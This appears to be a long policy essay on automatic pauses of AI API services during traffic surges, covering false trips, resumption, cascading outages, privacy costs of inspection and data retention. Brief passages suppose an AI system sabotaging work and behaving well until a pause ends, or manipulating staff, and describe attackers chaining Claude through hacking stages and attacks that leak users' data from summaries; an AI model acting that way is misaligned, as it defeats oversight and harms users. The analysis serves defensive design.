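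*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking. It matches each account's behaviour to a standard catalogue of attack techniques and scores the account's risk from 0 to 100. The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its risk score (0.27, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign scored 100 but used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out because its software let Claude chain the stages of an attack together, from scouting a network to taking data out of it, and make decisions along the way.

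The best single predictor was lateral movement, which means using one compromised machine to reach others on the same network. The 54 accounts that used Claude for this scored an average of 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall. Guru and colleagues conclude that the most dangerous attackers are not always the most conspicuous or prolific, so a trigger based on volume could miss them.

The finding about chaining relies heavily on one campaign, though, and the study covered only accounts that Anthropic had already caught. The finding can help a provider rank attackers, but it doesn't show how to tell them from security staff paid to test a company's defences. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic says it believes that many of the tool calls that looked like data theft were tests, so even reading the content may not show whether a surge is an attack.

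Lee and Elmore report in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* that suspicious behaviour on websites often begins partway through a visit, and that control can pass from a person to an agent and back. A provider that examined only the first request of each session would miss these changes. It could instead sample sessions from the surge and follow each one from start to finish, though probably not before an automatic pause.

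### Whether the total still matters

If these details determine whether a surge is an emergency, measuring total traffic may seem redundant. A provider could continuously check every agent program for repeated failures, and would then notice the faulty update long before it added 20% to total traffic. The total also doesn't show which program is at fault.

The usual reply is that the total is easy to measure and covers everything, so a provider can use it to decide when to look more closely. *Botz-4-Sale* describes a defence that works this way. In one of its examples, a server that normally runs at 40% of capacity starts giving visitors puzzles when the load reaches 70% and stops when it falls back to 50%. Visitors face no puzzles on ordinary days. A provider could likewise save its slower and more intrusive checks for the few occasions when the total is abnormal.

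The objection is largely right about the faults a provider can anticipate. Comparing hashes or sorting traffic by program takes little work, so the provider has no good reason to wait for the total before doing either. The total is more useful for problems that nobody has written a check for, and for traffic that the provider has assigned to the wrong program or can't assign at all. It also gives staff a reason to investigate when every separate count is slightly high but none has crossed its threshold.

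If the checks run only after total volume jumps, an attacker can avoid them by keeping its own volume low. A provider should therefore also run them at random times on ordinary days, which would give it the record of normal results it needs to interpret a real surge.

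## What a trip should do and what a wrong one costs

The quick checks take minutes, so the provider has to decide in advance what its software will do before the results are in. Most of the options are much milder than a pause. The times in this table are rough estimates:

| Response | What it stops | What it breaks | Time to undo | Alarm that could justify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert staff | Nothing by itself | Uses staff time | None | Any unexplained rise |
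| Freeze growth at the current level | Further growth | Turns away new users | Minutes | A trip on one count, for half an hour or so |
| Refuse new agent sessions | New agents, including those that other agents start | Scheduled jobs | Minutes, then a backlog | A jump in new sessions per active account |
| Disable risky tools | Payments, shell commands or other chosen actions | Any job that needs the tool | Minutes, but customers may have to restart failed jobs | The same tool call repeating across many accounts |
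| Throttle | Part of all activity | Slows everyone and causes retries | Minutes to hours | An overload, or a fault that staff are still diagnosing |
| Pause agents | All agent work on the provider's models | Unfinished tasks and automated business processes | Hours | Signs of harm across several agent programs |
| Pause everything | All use of the models | Chat and every product built on the API | Hours to a day | A confirmed emergency that staff can't isolate |

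The provider can apply most of these measures to one account, one agent program or the whole service, and that choice often matters more than how severe the measure is. Pausing a program that carries 2% of traffic stops one-fifth as much work as throttling all traffic by 10%.

A freeze is probably the best automatic response to an unexplained rise. Its value depends on how fast the emergency is growing. If 10,600 runaway agents are doubling every hour, a half-hour freeze prevents about 4,400 more from starting. If they are doubling every ten minutes, it prevents about 74,000. But a freeze on total traffic would give each free slot to whoever asked next, so agents that retry every few seconds would get slots ahead of people who try twice and give up. Capping each agent program at its current level would be better. A viral app would then have to turn new users away for half an hour while the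 rest of the service ran normally.

Refusing new sessions stops agents from multiplying but leaves existing ones running, including any thousands of coding agents that are already stuck. Disabling the tool that stuck agents keep calling would help with those. The provider can stop the model from requesting a tool even when the tool runs on a customer's computer. This is drastic if the tool is the shell, which accounted for over a third of the tool calls in the *AgentLogs* dataset.

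AWS, Amazon's cloud business, already recommends automatic cut-offs for individual tools. Its *AGENTOPS04-BP03 Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations* gives the example of software that blocks a tool when half the calls to it fail within 60 seconds, then tests it again after 30 seconds. This rule responds to failures rather than volume, so a popular new app wouldn't trip it unless the app's tools were also failing.

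A traffic surge alone could hardly justify pausing everything. That would cut off millions of people who are only chatting, and possibly the security staff using the model to investigate. A full pause makes sense only if the model itself is behaving dangerously in many programs and the provider can't tell which sessions are affected.

In 2020, automated software tests were overloading the internal systems of Slack, the workplace messaging company, and it introduced breakers cautiously. Slack's *Slowing Down to Speed Up* describes how the breakers at first only announced a problem in a chat channel, and later began to delay or drop tests. Slack's internal tools then went two years without a cascading failure, in which one overloaded system brings down the next. But the tests belonged to Slack's own engineers, who could wait, and a provider's customers may be less patient.

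The software also needs a rule for when its own meter breaks. Slack's breakers let work through in that case. By contrast, OpenAI (2026) reported that when a system supporting its rate limits became unhealthy on 2 June 2026, Codex rejected requests for up to 50 minutes as if customers had exceeded their limits. A surge trigger should probably let traffic through, as Slack's breakers do, but a broken meter should immediately alert someone, because an attacker might break it on purpose.

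### Tasks cut off halfway

Pausing an agent partway through a task can do harm by leaving the task unfinished. The agent may have moved only half of a customer database, or cancelled an old insurance policy without buying the new one. The pause stops only the model, so a script the agent has already started will keep running on the customer's machine with nothing to check the result.

The provider can reduce the damage by letting each agent finish its current step, saving the session and refusing the next request. This takes little time, since a busy agent typically makes a request every eight or nine seconds. The agent can then continue from where it stopped, although this doesn't repair the customer's database.

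The wasted computing is a smaller problem. Google's API traffic equals the output of about 53,000 busy agents. If half of it comes from agents, that is 26,500 sessions. If a pause interrupts each one halfway through an average run of 112 requests, restarting them all would repeat about 128 billion tokens, or four minutes of Google's traffic. Long sessions are more likely to be running when the pause comes, so the true figure could be several times higher, but even that would be less than half an hour of traffic.

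AWS recommends that customers plan a series of fallbacks for critical work, ending with a person doing it by hand. That works if the company still has people who know how to do the work. ITPro quotes a warning that the effects of even short AI interruptions can spread across several teams and their dealings with customers.

### Exemptions

Some customers, such as a hospital that uses a model to sort urgent messages, need the service to keep running. Tomašev and colleagues would spare essential activity from a system-wide pause but don't define it. A provider can't work out a definition during an emergency, so it would have to register essential uses beforehand.

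An attacker could also exploit an exemption by stealing an exempt customer's key. The provider should exempt only a specific use at its normal volume, and still pause the rest of the customer's account. If exempt uses make up 5% of traffic and each may rise by up to a fifth, they can add only 1% to the total. At Google's scale, that 1% is still enough for about 530 busy agents, and an attacker could also replace the customer's real traffic. Staff therefore need to watch exempt accounts closely during a pause.

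### Who may resume, and on what evidence

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes detailed rules for pausing and resuming, though for training runs in a hypothetical US government project. Any member of the technical staff could have a run halted through one designated contact, who would not interact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The staff might have to justify the halt in a report within the hour, and a longer pause would need approval from more senior people. Before training resumed, the technical team would have to present a board of experts with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that continuing is safe.

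Stopping a training run mainly delays the developer, while stopping an API hurts customers within seconds. A provider can still copy the rule that junior staff may order a short, narrow pause and only senior staff may extend or widen it. Whoever decides to resume should not be responsible for that quarter's sales.

The evidence needed to resume depends on what caused the trip. A cause that looks harmless should explain both the size and the timing of the rise. After a software fault, staff should see the corrected program finish a sample of real sessions normally. Resuming after suspected sabotage by an AI system requires much stronger evidence, because the system might behave well until the pause ends.

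It is harder to say what should happen if nobody decides whether to end a pause. An automatic expiry limits the harm from a false trip, but an attacker can wait for it. Without one, customers could stay cut off while managers argue. The sensible compromise is to let freezes and throttles expire unless someone renews them, but to keep a pause on one program in force once there is evidence against that program, since few customers suffer if that pause is a mistake.

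Resuming all at once is risky because of the backlog. If a provider that can handle 100 units of work an hour normally runs at 80% of capacity and pauses for an hour, it misses 80 units. If customers still want all of that work done, catching up takes four hours, because the provider has only 20 units of spare capacity an hour. In general, recovery takes u/(1 − u) times as long as the pause, where u is the share of capacity normally in use. If customers resubmitted everything within the first hour, demand would be double the baseline and would trip the trigger again.

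An incident at OpenAI on 4 March 2026 shows how a restart can go wrong. A protective breaker had paused some of the software that assigns computing capacity to models, but other software kept queueing changes based on outdated information. When the breaker released, all the changes ran together, which took many model servers out of service at once and caused about half an hour of errors (OpenAI, 2026).

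The other incident is the closest to an actual false trip. On 23 July 2026, a supplier's faulty network maintenance disrupted ChatGPT, the API and Codex. Service began to recover at 11:16 a.m. Pacific time, but then the supplier's automatic protection against denial-of-service attacks switched on in more regions and dropped OpenAI's traffic. OpenAI (2026) reported that full recovery took until 2:26 p.m., after engineers had persuaded the supplier to lift the protection. OpenAI doesn't say what triggered it, but a rush of returning traffic is a plausible cause. The protection prolonged the outage by up to three hours, nearly as long as the original fault had lasted.

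A provider should therefore readmit traffic in stages, perhaps a tenth at first, and raise the baseline to allow for the backlog. It should also discard queued work that is no longer useful, as Slack does with tests of outdated code.

### When one provider's pause overloads the others

Suppose each of three providers can handle 100 units of traffic and normally handles 80. One pauses, and its users split evenly between the other two. Demand at each rises from 80 to 120, which is 50% above normal and 20% above capacity. If both are set to pause when demand rises by 40%, all three services will be down, although at most one had an emergency.

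If a fraction f of the users move, demand at each of the two remaining providers rises by f/2. Both become overloaded once half the users move and trip once 80% do. With five equal providers instead of three, demand at each of the other four would rise by at most 25%, enough to fill them but not to trip them. A trigger that counts only served traffic would never trip with either three or five providers.

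A narrow pause displaces far less traffic. If the provider pauses one program that generates 2% of its traffic, demand at each of the other two providers rises by only 1%. But if users have set the program to switch models automatically, its fault may recur at another provider.

Retries make the overload worse. Suppose 60% of the users move, raising demand at each remaining provider from 80 requests to 104, well below the trigger. Customers' software tries each refused request up to three more times. If q is the chance that any attempt fails, the provider receives L = 104 × (1 + q + q² + q³) requests. It can answer 100 of them, so q = 1 − 100/L, which gives q = 0.44 and L = 180. The request count has then risen by about 125%, while real demand has risen by 30%. A 40% trigger that counts requests would therefore trip long before one that counts distinct tasks.

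Retries can also keep a provider overloaded after the displaced users have left. Suppose customers' software times out on a slow answer and resends the request, while the provider's machines keep working on the original. Every task now takes twice the computing. Demand is back to 80, but the load is 160 against a capacity of 100, so answers stay slow and the retries continue. The overload ends only if demand falls below 50 or someone stops the retries.

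Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues named this a metastable failure in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). Something other than the event that started the overload may be sustaining it, so removing that event may not help. A provider that runs close to capacity is more exposed because a smaller disturbance can trigger the failure.

AI providers have to deal with retries. When demand exceeded capacity for one of its models on 10 February 2026, OpenAI refused some requests and switched off certain retries to keep them from making the overload worse. Microsoft had similar trouble in November, when a software bug, extra traffic and reduced capacity overwhelmed servers during recovery, according to *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026).

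Some overloads end soon after their cause is removed. On 14 July 2026 a configuration change sent too much of ChatGPT's web traffic to too few machines, and users saw errors for about 40 minutes. OpenAI (2026) reported that service recovered about a minute after engineers reversed the change. The company planned to limit how much traffic can move at once, which would also be useful for routers. Customers' software can help by waiting longer after each failed request and adding a random delay, so that customers don't all retry at once.

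### The outages of 3 September 2026

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on the morning of 3 September 2026, and it looked as if users leaving one service had brought down the next. The companies first reported problems between 6:23 and 7:45 a.m. Pacific time, and OpenAI was apparently the last to do so.

The companies' explanations don't mention overflow. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, confirmed an outage at its data centre in Memphis. Anthropic blamed an unspecified infrastructure issue. OpenAI blamed a routing error that began at about 7:43 and said it had introduced a fix by 8:17, though ChatGPT and Codex later had errors again. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports these explanations and says that public information had not confirmed a common cause.

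Claude and Grok may have failed together because they shared machines. Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceXAI, which apologised to its "compute partners" for the outage. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) puts the start of both outages at around 6:30, but Anthropic had not said whether they were connected. The link is unproven, but if it is real, the three-provider example is too optimistic, because one failure could remove capacity from two providers just as their users looked for a third.

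Users moving from Claude could still have added to OpenAI's trouble, but Mathrubhumi (2026), an Indian news outlet, found no verified evidence that they had brought ChatGPT down.

None of the three companies blamed a rival's outage. The nearest case is Claude's failure on 2 March 2026, which Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'* links to people leaving ChatGPT in protest at OpenAI's deal with the US military. ChatGPT was still working when they left. StatusGator's *Did ChatGPT take down Claude?* (2026) says there is no public evidence for the link and that Claude had already failed several times in the preceding weeks. The arithmetic makes a chain of outages from one provider to another a reasonable prediction, but these incidents don't confirm it.

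### How much downtime a false pause would add

AI services already fail fairly often. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* calculates from the companies' own figures that ChatGPT was down for about eight hours in 90 days and Claude for about 13. At that rate, ChatGPT is down for about 32 hours a year and Claude for about 53. Five one-hour false pauses in a year would add 16% to ChatGPT's downtime and 9% to Claude's. One day-long pause while staff looked for the cause would add 75% to ChatGPT's downtime and 45% to Claude's.

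This is a fairly good argument that short false pauses are tolerable. But the harm is greater than it implies, because many ordinary incidents affect only some users or features, while a full pause stops the service for everyone. Customers may also forgive a breakdown more easily than a deliberate stop that turns out to be a mistake.

Ookla, a company that analyses internet performance, counted days of unusual disruption at ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot. There were six in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the fourth quarter and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026). Ookla counted each service separately, so a day when two services were disrupted counts twice. The data measure complaints that users submitted to the website Downdetector, not traffic or hours of downtime.

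Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 days, partly because of the method. A day counts if a service gets more than ten times its own median number of daily reports over the whole study (January 2025 to mid-April 2026). Claude had almost no reports until July 2025, so its median is low and its later growth made the limit easy to pass. ChatGPT had only two such days in the quarter, although it produced four of the five largest spikes in the study. The rise from six to 51 probably reflects worse disruption as well as more users, but we can't tell from it how often a traffic trigger would have tripped.

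### Floods and rushes

Once people know that a surge causes a pause, someone may create a surge on purpose. A competitor, a blackmailer, or a hacker who wants a victim's AI security tools switched off could benefit. Adding 20% to Google's API traffic for ten minutes would take about 64 billion tokens. At 12 cents per million, the average price for agentic keys on OpenRouter in November, that would cost about $7,700. At $5 per million it would cost about $320,000. If the attacker used stolen keys, the keys' owners would pay. Even the higher price is far less than the $20 million assumed earlier as the cost of a pause to customers.

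The attacker would also need enough accounts to match the traffic of 10,600 busy agents without hitting rate limits. That is difficult but possible, given the reseller that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. Keeping the threshold secret would help little, because the attacker could keep adding traffic until it triggered a pause. A better defence is to restrict only the accounts or programs behind the rise, so that a flood mostly cuts off the attacker's own access.

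Honest users could also cause trouble by rushing in before a pause they expect. The usual example is the circuit breaker that China's stock exchanges introduced in January 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300 share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall ended it for the day. The market hit both limits on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, and again on 7 January. Both times, the index reached the 7% limit within minutes of trading resuming, and on 7 January the session lasted under half an hour. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

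Economists call the suspected cause a magnet effect, in which investors sell quickly as prices approach the limit because they fear being unable to sell later, and their selling pushes prices to the limit. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) show in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* that this can happen in a mathematical model of a market. The speed of the second falls fits the theory well. But two days in one market are weak evidence, and investors had other reasons to sell, including a weakening currency and the approaching end of a ban on share sales by large shareholders. Prices also kept falling that month without the breaker.

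The evidence for AI services is weaker still, because an AI customer who expects a pause wants to finish a job, whereas a shareholder wants to sell before the price drops further. Many customers would switch to another provider. But if a provider announces a throttle and people know that a pause comes next, some will start their long jobs early, and scheduling software could do so for thousands of customers at once. The incentive is strongest if sessions already running may continue during the pause. A provider can weaken it by letting agents finish only their current step and by refusing new sessions as soon as it announces a throttle. It should also leave a wide gap between the throttle and pause thresholds. China's limits were only two percentage points apart, while the first two US limits are six points apart.

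## What counting and inspecting usage cost in privacy

Before staff can safely end a pause, they have to find out what caused the surge, and that means looking at customers' records more closely than the trigger does. Each kind of record explains more than the one above it, and exposes more:

| Record | What it adds about a surge | Whom it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Provider-wide total | That traffic has jumped | Almost never anyone |
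| Totals by model, region or agent program | Where the jump is | A company that dominates a small category |
| Counts per account | Which customers are behind it | Every business customer, and anyone with a personal account |
| Tool calls and their times | What kind of work the agents are doing, and whether they are stuck | The account's users, through their hours and projects |
| Summaries of content | What the work is for | Anyone whose details survive the summary |
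| Content | Nearly everything the provider can know | Users and the people they mention |

### When a customer becomes identifiable

Usage counts can identify a company even if no one looks at its account. If a region has only two customers, each can subtract its own usage from the regional total to learn the other's. Counts per account identify every business customer directly. Replacing names with codes helps only a little, because an outsider could match a jump in one coded account's usage to a product launch in the news.

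A person with a personal account becomes identifiable at the same step, but an employee who shares a company account usually isn't identifiable until someone examines individual sessions.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) uses three tests of anonymity from draft guidelines by the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates EU privacy regulators. Data passes if no combination of details is unique to one person, nobody can match it to information about that person elsewhere, and it doesn't support a specific conclusion about an individual. A provider-wide usage total passes easily, but a minute-by-minute count for one developer's account probably fails all three tests because it shows when that developer works.

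### What timing and tools reveal without text

Timing can even reveal the subject of a conversation. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), a Microsoft study, tested what an eavesdropper on, for example, a café's wireless network could learn from a chatbot's encrypted traffic. Encryption hides the words of a reply but not the size and timing of the packets that carry it.

The researchers sent 28 models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, repeating each 100 times. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions and trained software to recognise the money-laundering conversations from packet sizes and timing. They estimated that if only one conversation in 10,000 was about money laundering, the software could pick out 5 to 20% of those conversations for 17 of the models, with no false matches. Padding the replies, grouping tokens and inserting fake packets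 each weakened this attack, but none stopped it.

The test covered one topic and single questions, and a provider's usage log doesn't need packet-level detail. But McDonald and Bar Or also describe earlier research in which a reply's length was enough to suggest which language a model was translating into. Usage logs normally record length because customers pay by the token.

Tool records can reveal even more, because customers often name their own tools. If a bank's account starts calling a tool named "search merger targets" at midnight, an observer can guess from the tool record alone that the bank is working on a merger.

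The fingerprints that help a provider spot repeated failures also reveal some information about the commands. Anyone with the log can guess a common command, compute its fingerprint and look for a match. The provider can prevent this by mixing a secret random value into each session's fingerprints and deleting that value when the session ends. Repeated calls within the session will still match, but nobody can test guesses after the value is deleted.

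### Why each trip leads to a closer look

Counting total traffic barely reduces privacy because the total leaves out who is doing what, but that also means staff can't use it to explain a surge. After the trigger stops the service and customers get angry, staff will want to see account counts, then tool records, then content, until they find an explanation. The main loss of privacy from a traffic trigger therefore comes from what people do after it trips.

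How much privacy users lose depends heavily on the threshold. Suppose each trip opens one hour of records and staff read 300 sessions. The most sensitive cumulative sum considered earlier would trip falsely about 560 times a year, which would open 6% of the year's records, and staff would read 168,000 sessions. Five false trips a year would open five hours of records, and staff would read 1,500 sessions. At 560 trips a year, inspections would be routine, and nobody would need a good reason to start one.

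Providers already scan a lot of content automatically for misuse, so triggering a pause would mostly add human readers and a reason to keep records longer.

### Adding noise to published counts

A provider may want to publish its counts so that outsiders can judge the trigger. Someone could then work out a customer's usage by comparing the totals before and after that customer left. Differential privacy guards against this by adding random noise to each published number.

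Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. Let x and x′ be two datasets that differ by one record, which here means one account's calls in one minute. A method M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results E:

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

The privacy parameter ε limits how much one account can affect the result, so a smaller ε gives more privacy. A second parameter, δ, is a small allowance for that limit to fail, and it can be zero. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, one account's presence can make any published result at most about 11% more likely.

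Suppose the provider counts at most 10,000 calls a minute from any account. The usual method draws noise from a Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked curve centred on zero, with a scale of 10,000 / 0.1 = 100,000. Its standard deviation is √2 times the scale, or about 141,000 calls. If total traffic is 10 million calls a minute, that is 1.4% of the total but 14 times the most that any one account can add. Ten accounts at the cap would together add less than one standard deviation, though the formal privacy guarantee weakens as the group grows.

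The noise stays the same size however small the total is. If every request to Google's API were as long as the average agentic request on OpenRouter, Google would handle about 370,000 requests a minute, and the noise would be 38% of the total. Cutting the cap to 1,000 calls would reduce the noise to 3.8%, but a customer with a thousand busy agents makes about 7,000 requests a minute, so most of its traffic would go uncounted.

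Repeated releases need more noise because their privacy parameters add up. Publishing once a minute for a day with a parameter of 0.1 each time gives a combined parameter of 144, which is too high to protect anyone. Keeping the combined parameter at 0.1 with the simple method would take 1,440 times as much noise, or about 20 times the 10-million total. With more efficient methods, the noise grows roughly with the square root of the number of releases, but that still means about 38 times as much noise, which is over half the total.

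A provider should therefore publish counts rarely, perhaps one figure a week. The trigger can still use exact counts, since they never leave the company. Noise protects only the individual accounts included in a count, so a provider that wants to hide the count from its rivals needs other methods.

### Clio and what followed it

When counts can't explain a surge, a provider can have a model summarise many conversations at once instead of letting staff read them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic does this. A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wants done, and leaves out private details. Software groups similar answers and drops groups with too few accounts or conversations. Another model summarises each remaining group, again without private details, and a final check removes any summary that still contains private details.

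In a test on 19,476 artificial chats, Clio recovered the correct categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final groups.

Clio can find some of the problems behind a surge. It exposed a network of automated accounts that were all asking for search-engine keywords on one topic, although none of the individual conversations broke Anthropic's rules. Anthropic also used it to look for unexpected problems after releasing a model that could operate a computer. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a provider could afford to use such a tool every time a harmless surge triggers a pause.

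However, Anthropic removes some of Clio's main privacy protections when it uses the tool for safety. It keeps small groups, skips the final privacy check and can link results to individual accounts, because it needs to find the people breaking the rules. Only a few authorised staff can see these results. An investigation after a surge triggers a pause would almost certainly work this way, so the reassuring audit is weak evidence of how private it would be. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that Clio misses rare behaviour. Anthropic took no automatic action on Clio's results alone, and a provider shouldn't start or end a pause on them alone either.

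Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights. In 2026 it let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, each study about 250,000 conversations without seeing the text. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that badly worded questions produced errors that were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. According to its appendix, a model asked to find a problem in every conversation will find one. Staff investigating a surge could easily ask for problems in this way, so their questions should allow the answer "nothing notable".

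Researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published results and failed. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack that succeeded against a local copy of Clio. The attacker knows a target's age, gender and one symptom, and submits many copies of a chat designed to be grouped with the target's chat and to make the summarising model reveal the target's illness. If a group needs at least 50 chats to be kept, the attacker submits 49, so the group is kept only if the target's chat joins it. The attack recovered the medical history from up to 65% of artificial medical chats, and an automated privacy check missed major leaks.

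Anthropic considers planting chats impractical, partly because an attacker wouldn't know when the company would sample conversations. Annamalai and colleagues answer that malicious users already send huge numbers of conversations. A surge trigger would strengthen their case, because an attacker who deliberately caused a surge could guess when the sampling would happen. The attacker would still need to see the summaries, which is a good reason not to publish them after a surge sets off the trigger.

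*Urania* describes a Google system that gives a formal privacy guarantee instead. The system adds noise to the group sizes and keyword counts, and the model that writes each summary receives only keywords from a fixed list. Google has since used it to compare viral trends with other uses of image generation (*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, 2026). The system could help explain a harmless surge from many users, but it hides small groups by design, so it would be a poor way to find the few accounts behind an attack.

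### Customers whose data are not stored

Some business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts or the model's answers after processing them. The trigger can still count these customers' traffic, and Anthropic keeps the results of its automated safety checks on that traffic. But if their agents cause a surge, staff generally can't review what the agents were doing.

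In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, even for customers with zero-retention agreements. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of variations of a forbidden prompt hoping one will work. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the company expected the rule to be unpopular and bad for business but called it essential.

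Anthropic's September report on misuse describes a reseller that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, and used a zero-retention service to hide what they sent. One grant application proposed making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator was back within days, and its users kept reaching Claude through zero-retention partners. Anthropic concludes that identifying misuse in such research requires "the rudimentary observability provided by data retention" and checks on who the customers are.

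The case only partly supports the argument. An automated check had already blocked the grant request, and the operator was able to return because of a failure to keep banned people out, which stored data might not have prevented. The storage rule wouldn't have applied, because it covers only Anthropic's Mythos-class models and this case involved weaker ones. But the case shows that people with something to hide seek out services that don't store their data.

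Businesses had practical reasons to object to the data retention requirement. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't adopt the models, and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that many firms work under strict rules about who may see legal advice or drug-safety reports. Letting another company store their data can also mean notifying all their customers and rewriting contracts.

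The broader privacy argument is that nobody can steal, demand or reuse data that don't exist. A promise to delete data is weaker than not storing them, because a court can override it. In May 2025 a US court hearing The New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI said the order didn't affect API customers using zero retention.

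Both companies have since moved towards a compromise in which software searches stored conversations for patterns, but the provider's staff can't read the conversations. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system that sends OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic's version keeps the data in the customer's cloud storage and sends alerts to the customer's security team. Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that this version entered public beta in November and that its alerts contain no prompts or answers.

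This seems better than storing everything with the provider or storing nothing. During a surge, though, the provider also needs to see activity across customers. After a faulty update like the one described earlier, counting every customer's alerts by category would show the pattern without exposing any content.

### Legal limits on sharing with governments

A government may want to see a provider's records after a pause that disrupts hospitals or banks. In the US, the main limit is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, though it is unclear how a law that old applies to AI services. The act generally bars companies that offer communication or remote computing services to the public from voluntarily giving customer records to the government. One exception applies when the company believes in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious injury. An unexplained surge would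 be unlikely to qualify, but evidence that agents were disabling a hospital's systems probably would.

US investigators can also compel disclosure. A subpoena is enough for names, payment details and session times, while more detailed records require a court order and content generally requires a warrant. A provider-wide total isn't a record about any particular customer, so a provider can normally share it freely.

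The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identifiable people, so it doesn't cover usage totals that can't be linked to anyone. A provider needs a legal basis, such as a legal obligation, to share an account record that can be linked to a person, and it may share only what the purpose requires. An order from a court outside the EU doesn't by itself provide that basis.

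The EU's highest court has also repeatedly rejected laws that made phone and internet companies keep everyone's traffic records to fight crime. It does allow such storage for a limited time when a country faces a serious threat to national security. Those rulings concern communications companies, but opponents would surely cite them against a law that made AI providers keep detailed usage records in case of a surge.

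### Rules for inspection after a trip

Anthropic's rules for the data it stores for 30 days are a reasonable starting point. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can in controlled circumstances, such as when an automated check flags possible harm. A tamper-proof log records each access. The company deletes the data after 30 days unless an automated check has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Inspection after a surge should have tighter rules, because a jump in total usage isn't evidence against any particular customer.

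Staff should work down the table of records one row at a time, and before opening each record, write down the question it would answer. They should look only at the accounts behind the rise, starting from when it began. If the cause is a broken coding agent, tool records may be enough to confirm it, and staff may need to read only the command that keeps failing.

When staff need to read content, a small sample is usually enough. If a fraction p of the sessions in a surge share some harmful feature, a random sample of about 3/p sessions has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. That means about 30 sessions for a feature present in 10% of them, and about 300 for one present in 1%. With a cap of 300 sessions, staff could therefore find any cause common enough to produce much of a surge. Reading more should require separate evidence, such as a victim's report.

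Access to customer records should expire after a day unless a senior person outside the investigation renews it. After a false trip, the provider should delete the copied records within a week or so and keep only the results of its checks, which it needs to improve the trigger. A trip shouldn't override a zero-retention agreement. The provider can ask customers with these agreements to examine their own records, and restrict their agents if they don't answer.

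An outside auditor should check the access log every few months and publish how many trips led staff to read content, how many customers that affected and how many of the trips were real. The provider should tell those customers once doing so wouldn't help an attacker. If more than about five false trips a year end with staff reading content, the auditor should be able to require a higher threshold or better checks. Otherwise the provider has little reason to fix the trigger, since its customers are the ones who lose privacy.

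## Combining counts from many providers

A provider can inspect only its own records, and some of the operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report used several companies' models at once. In the dating-app fraud, Claude wrote the conversations for more than 4,700 invented people. A smaller model from another company suggested short replies for real people hired to make the apps look genuine, and an image-editing model made profile pictures. No single conversation with Claude revealed the deception, and the other companies had even less evidence of it.

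Zhipu also split its work between providers. It wrote hacking challenges, used another US company's top model to solve them, and had Claude grade the answers. The platform that served life scientists used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Later it sent biology requests straight to more permissive models, so that Anthropic would never receive them.

Adding up the companies' traffic wouldn't have exposed any of these operations, because they were far too small. Anthropic found them by investigating accounts, and it shared what it learned with other AI companies. A combined count is useful when a large number of agents are spread so thinly across providers that no single provider notices a surge.

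### One request, several counts

Anyone combining counts from several providers first has to avoid counting the same work twice. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and shown the customers Claude's answers. Many of the relayed requests came from people using routers. A single request could go from a router to Moonshot and on to Claude, and the router's operator, Moonshot and Anthropic could each count it, although only Claude answered it.

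Xiaomi, by contrast, appears to have answered customers with its own model and then replayed their sessions through Claude to collect training data. Two models processed each request, so both should count toward total computing but only one toward customer demand.

These relays carried little traffic. At the average length of an agentic request, Moonshot's almost 300,000 requests in ten days come to about 2.6 billion tokens a day, or 0.006% of Google's API traffic. Ordinary routing matters far more to a combined count, because OpenRouter and the companies that run the models both count the same tokens. OpenRouter handled 250 trillion tokens in the last full week of November, or 36 trillion a day, which is over three-quarters of the daily traffic on Google's API in October.

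### Who can already see part of the total

Four kinds of organisation have a view across more than one provider:
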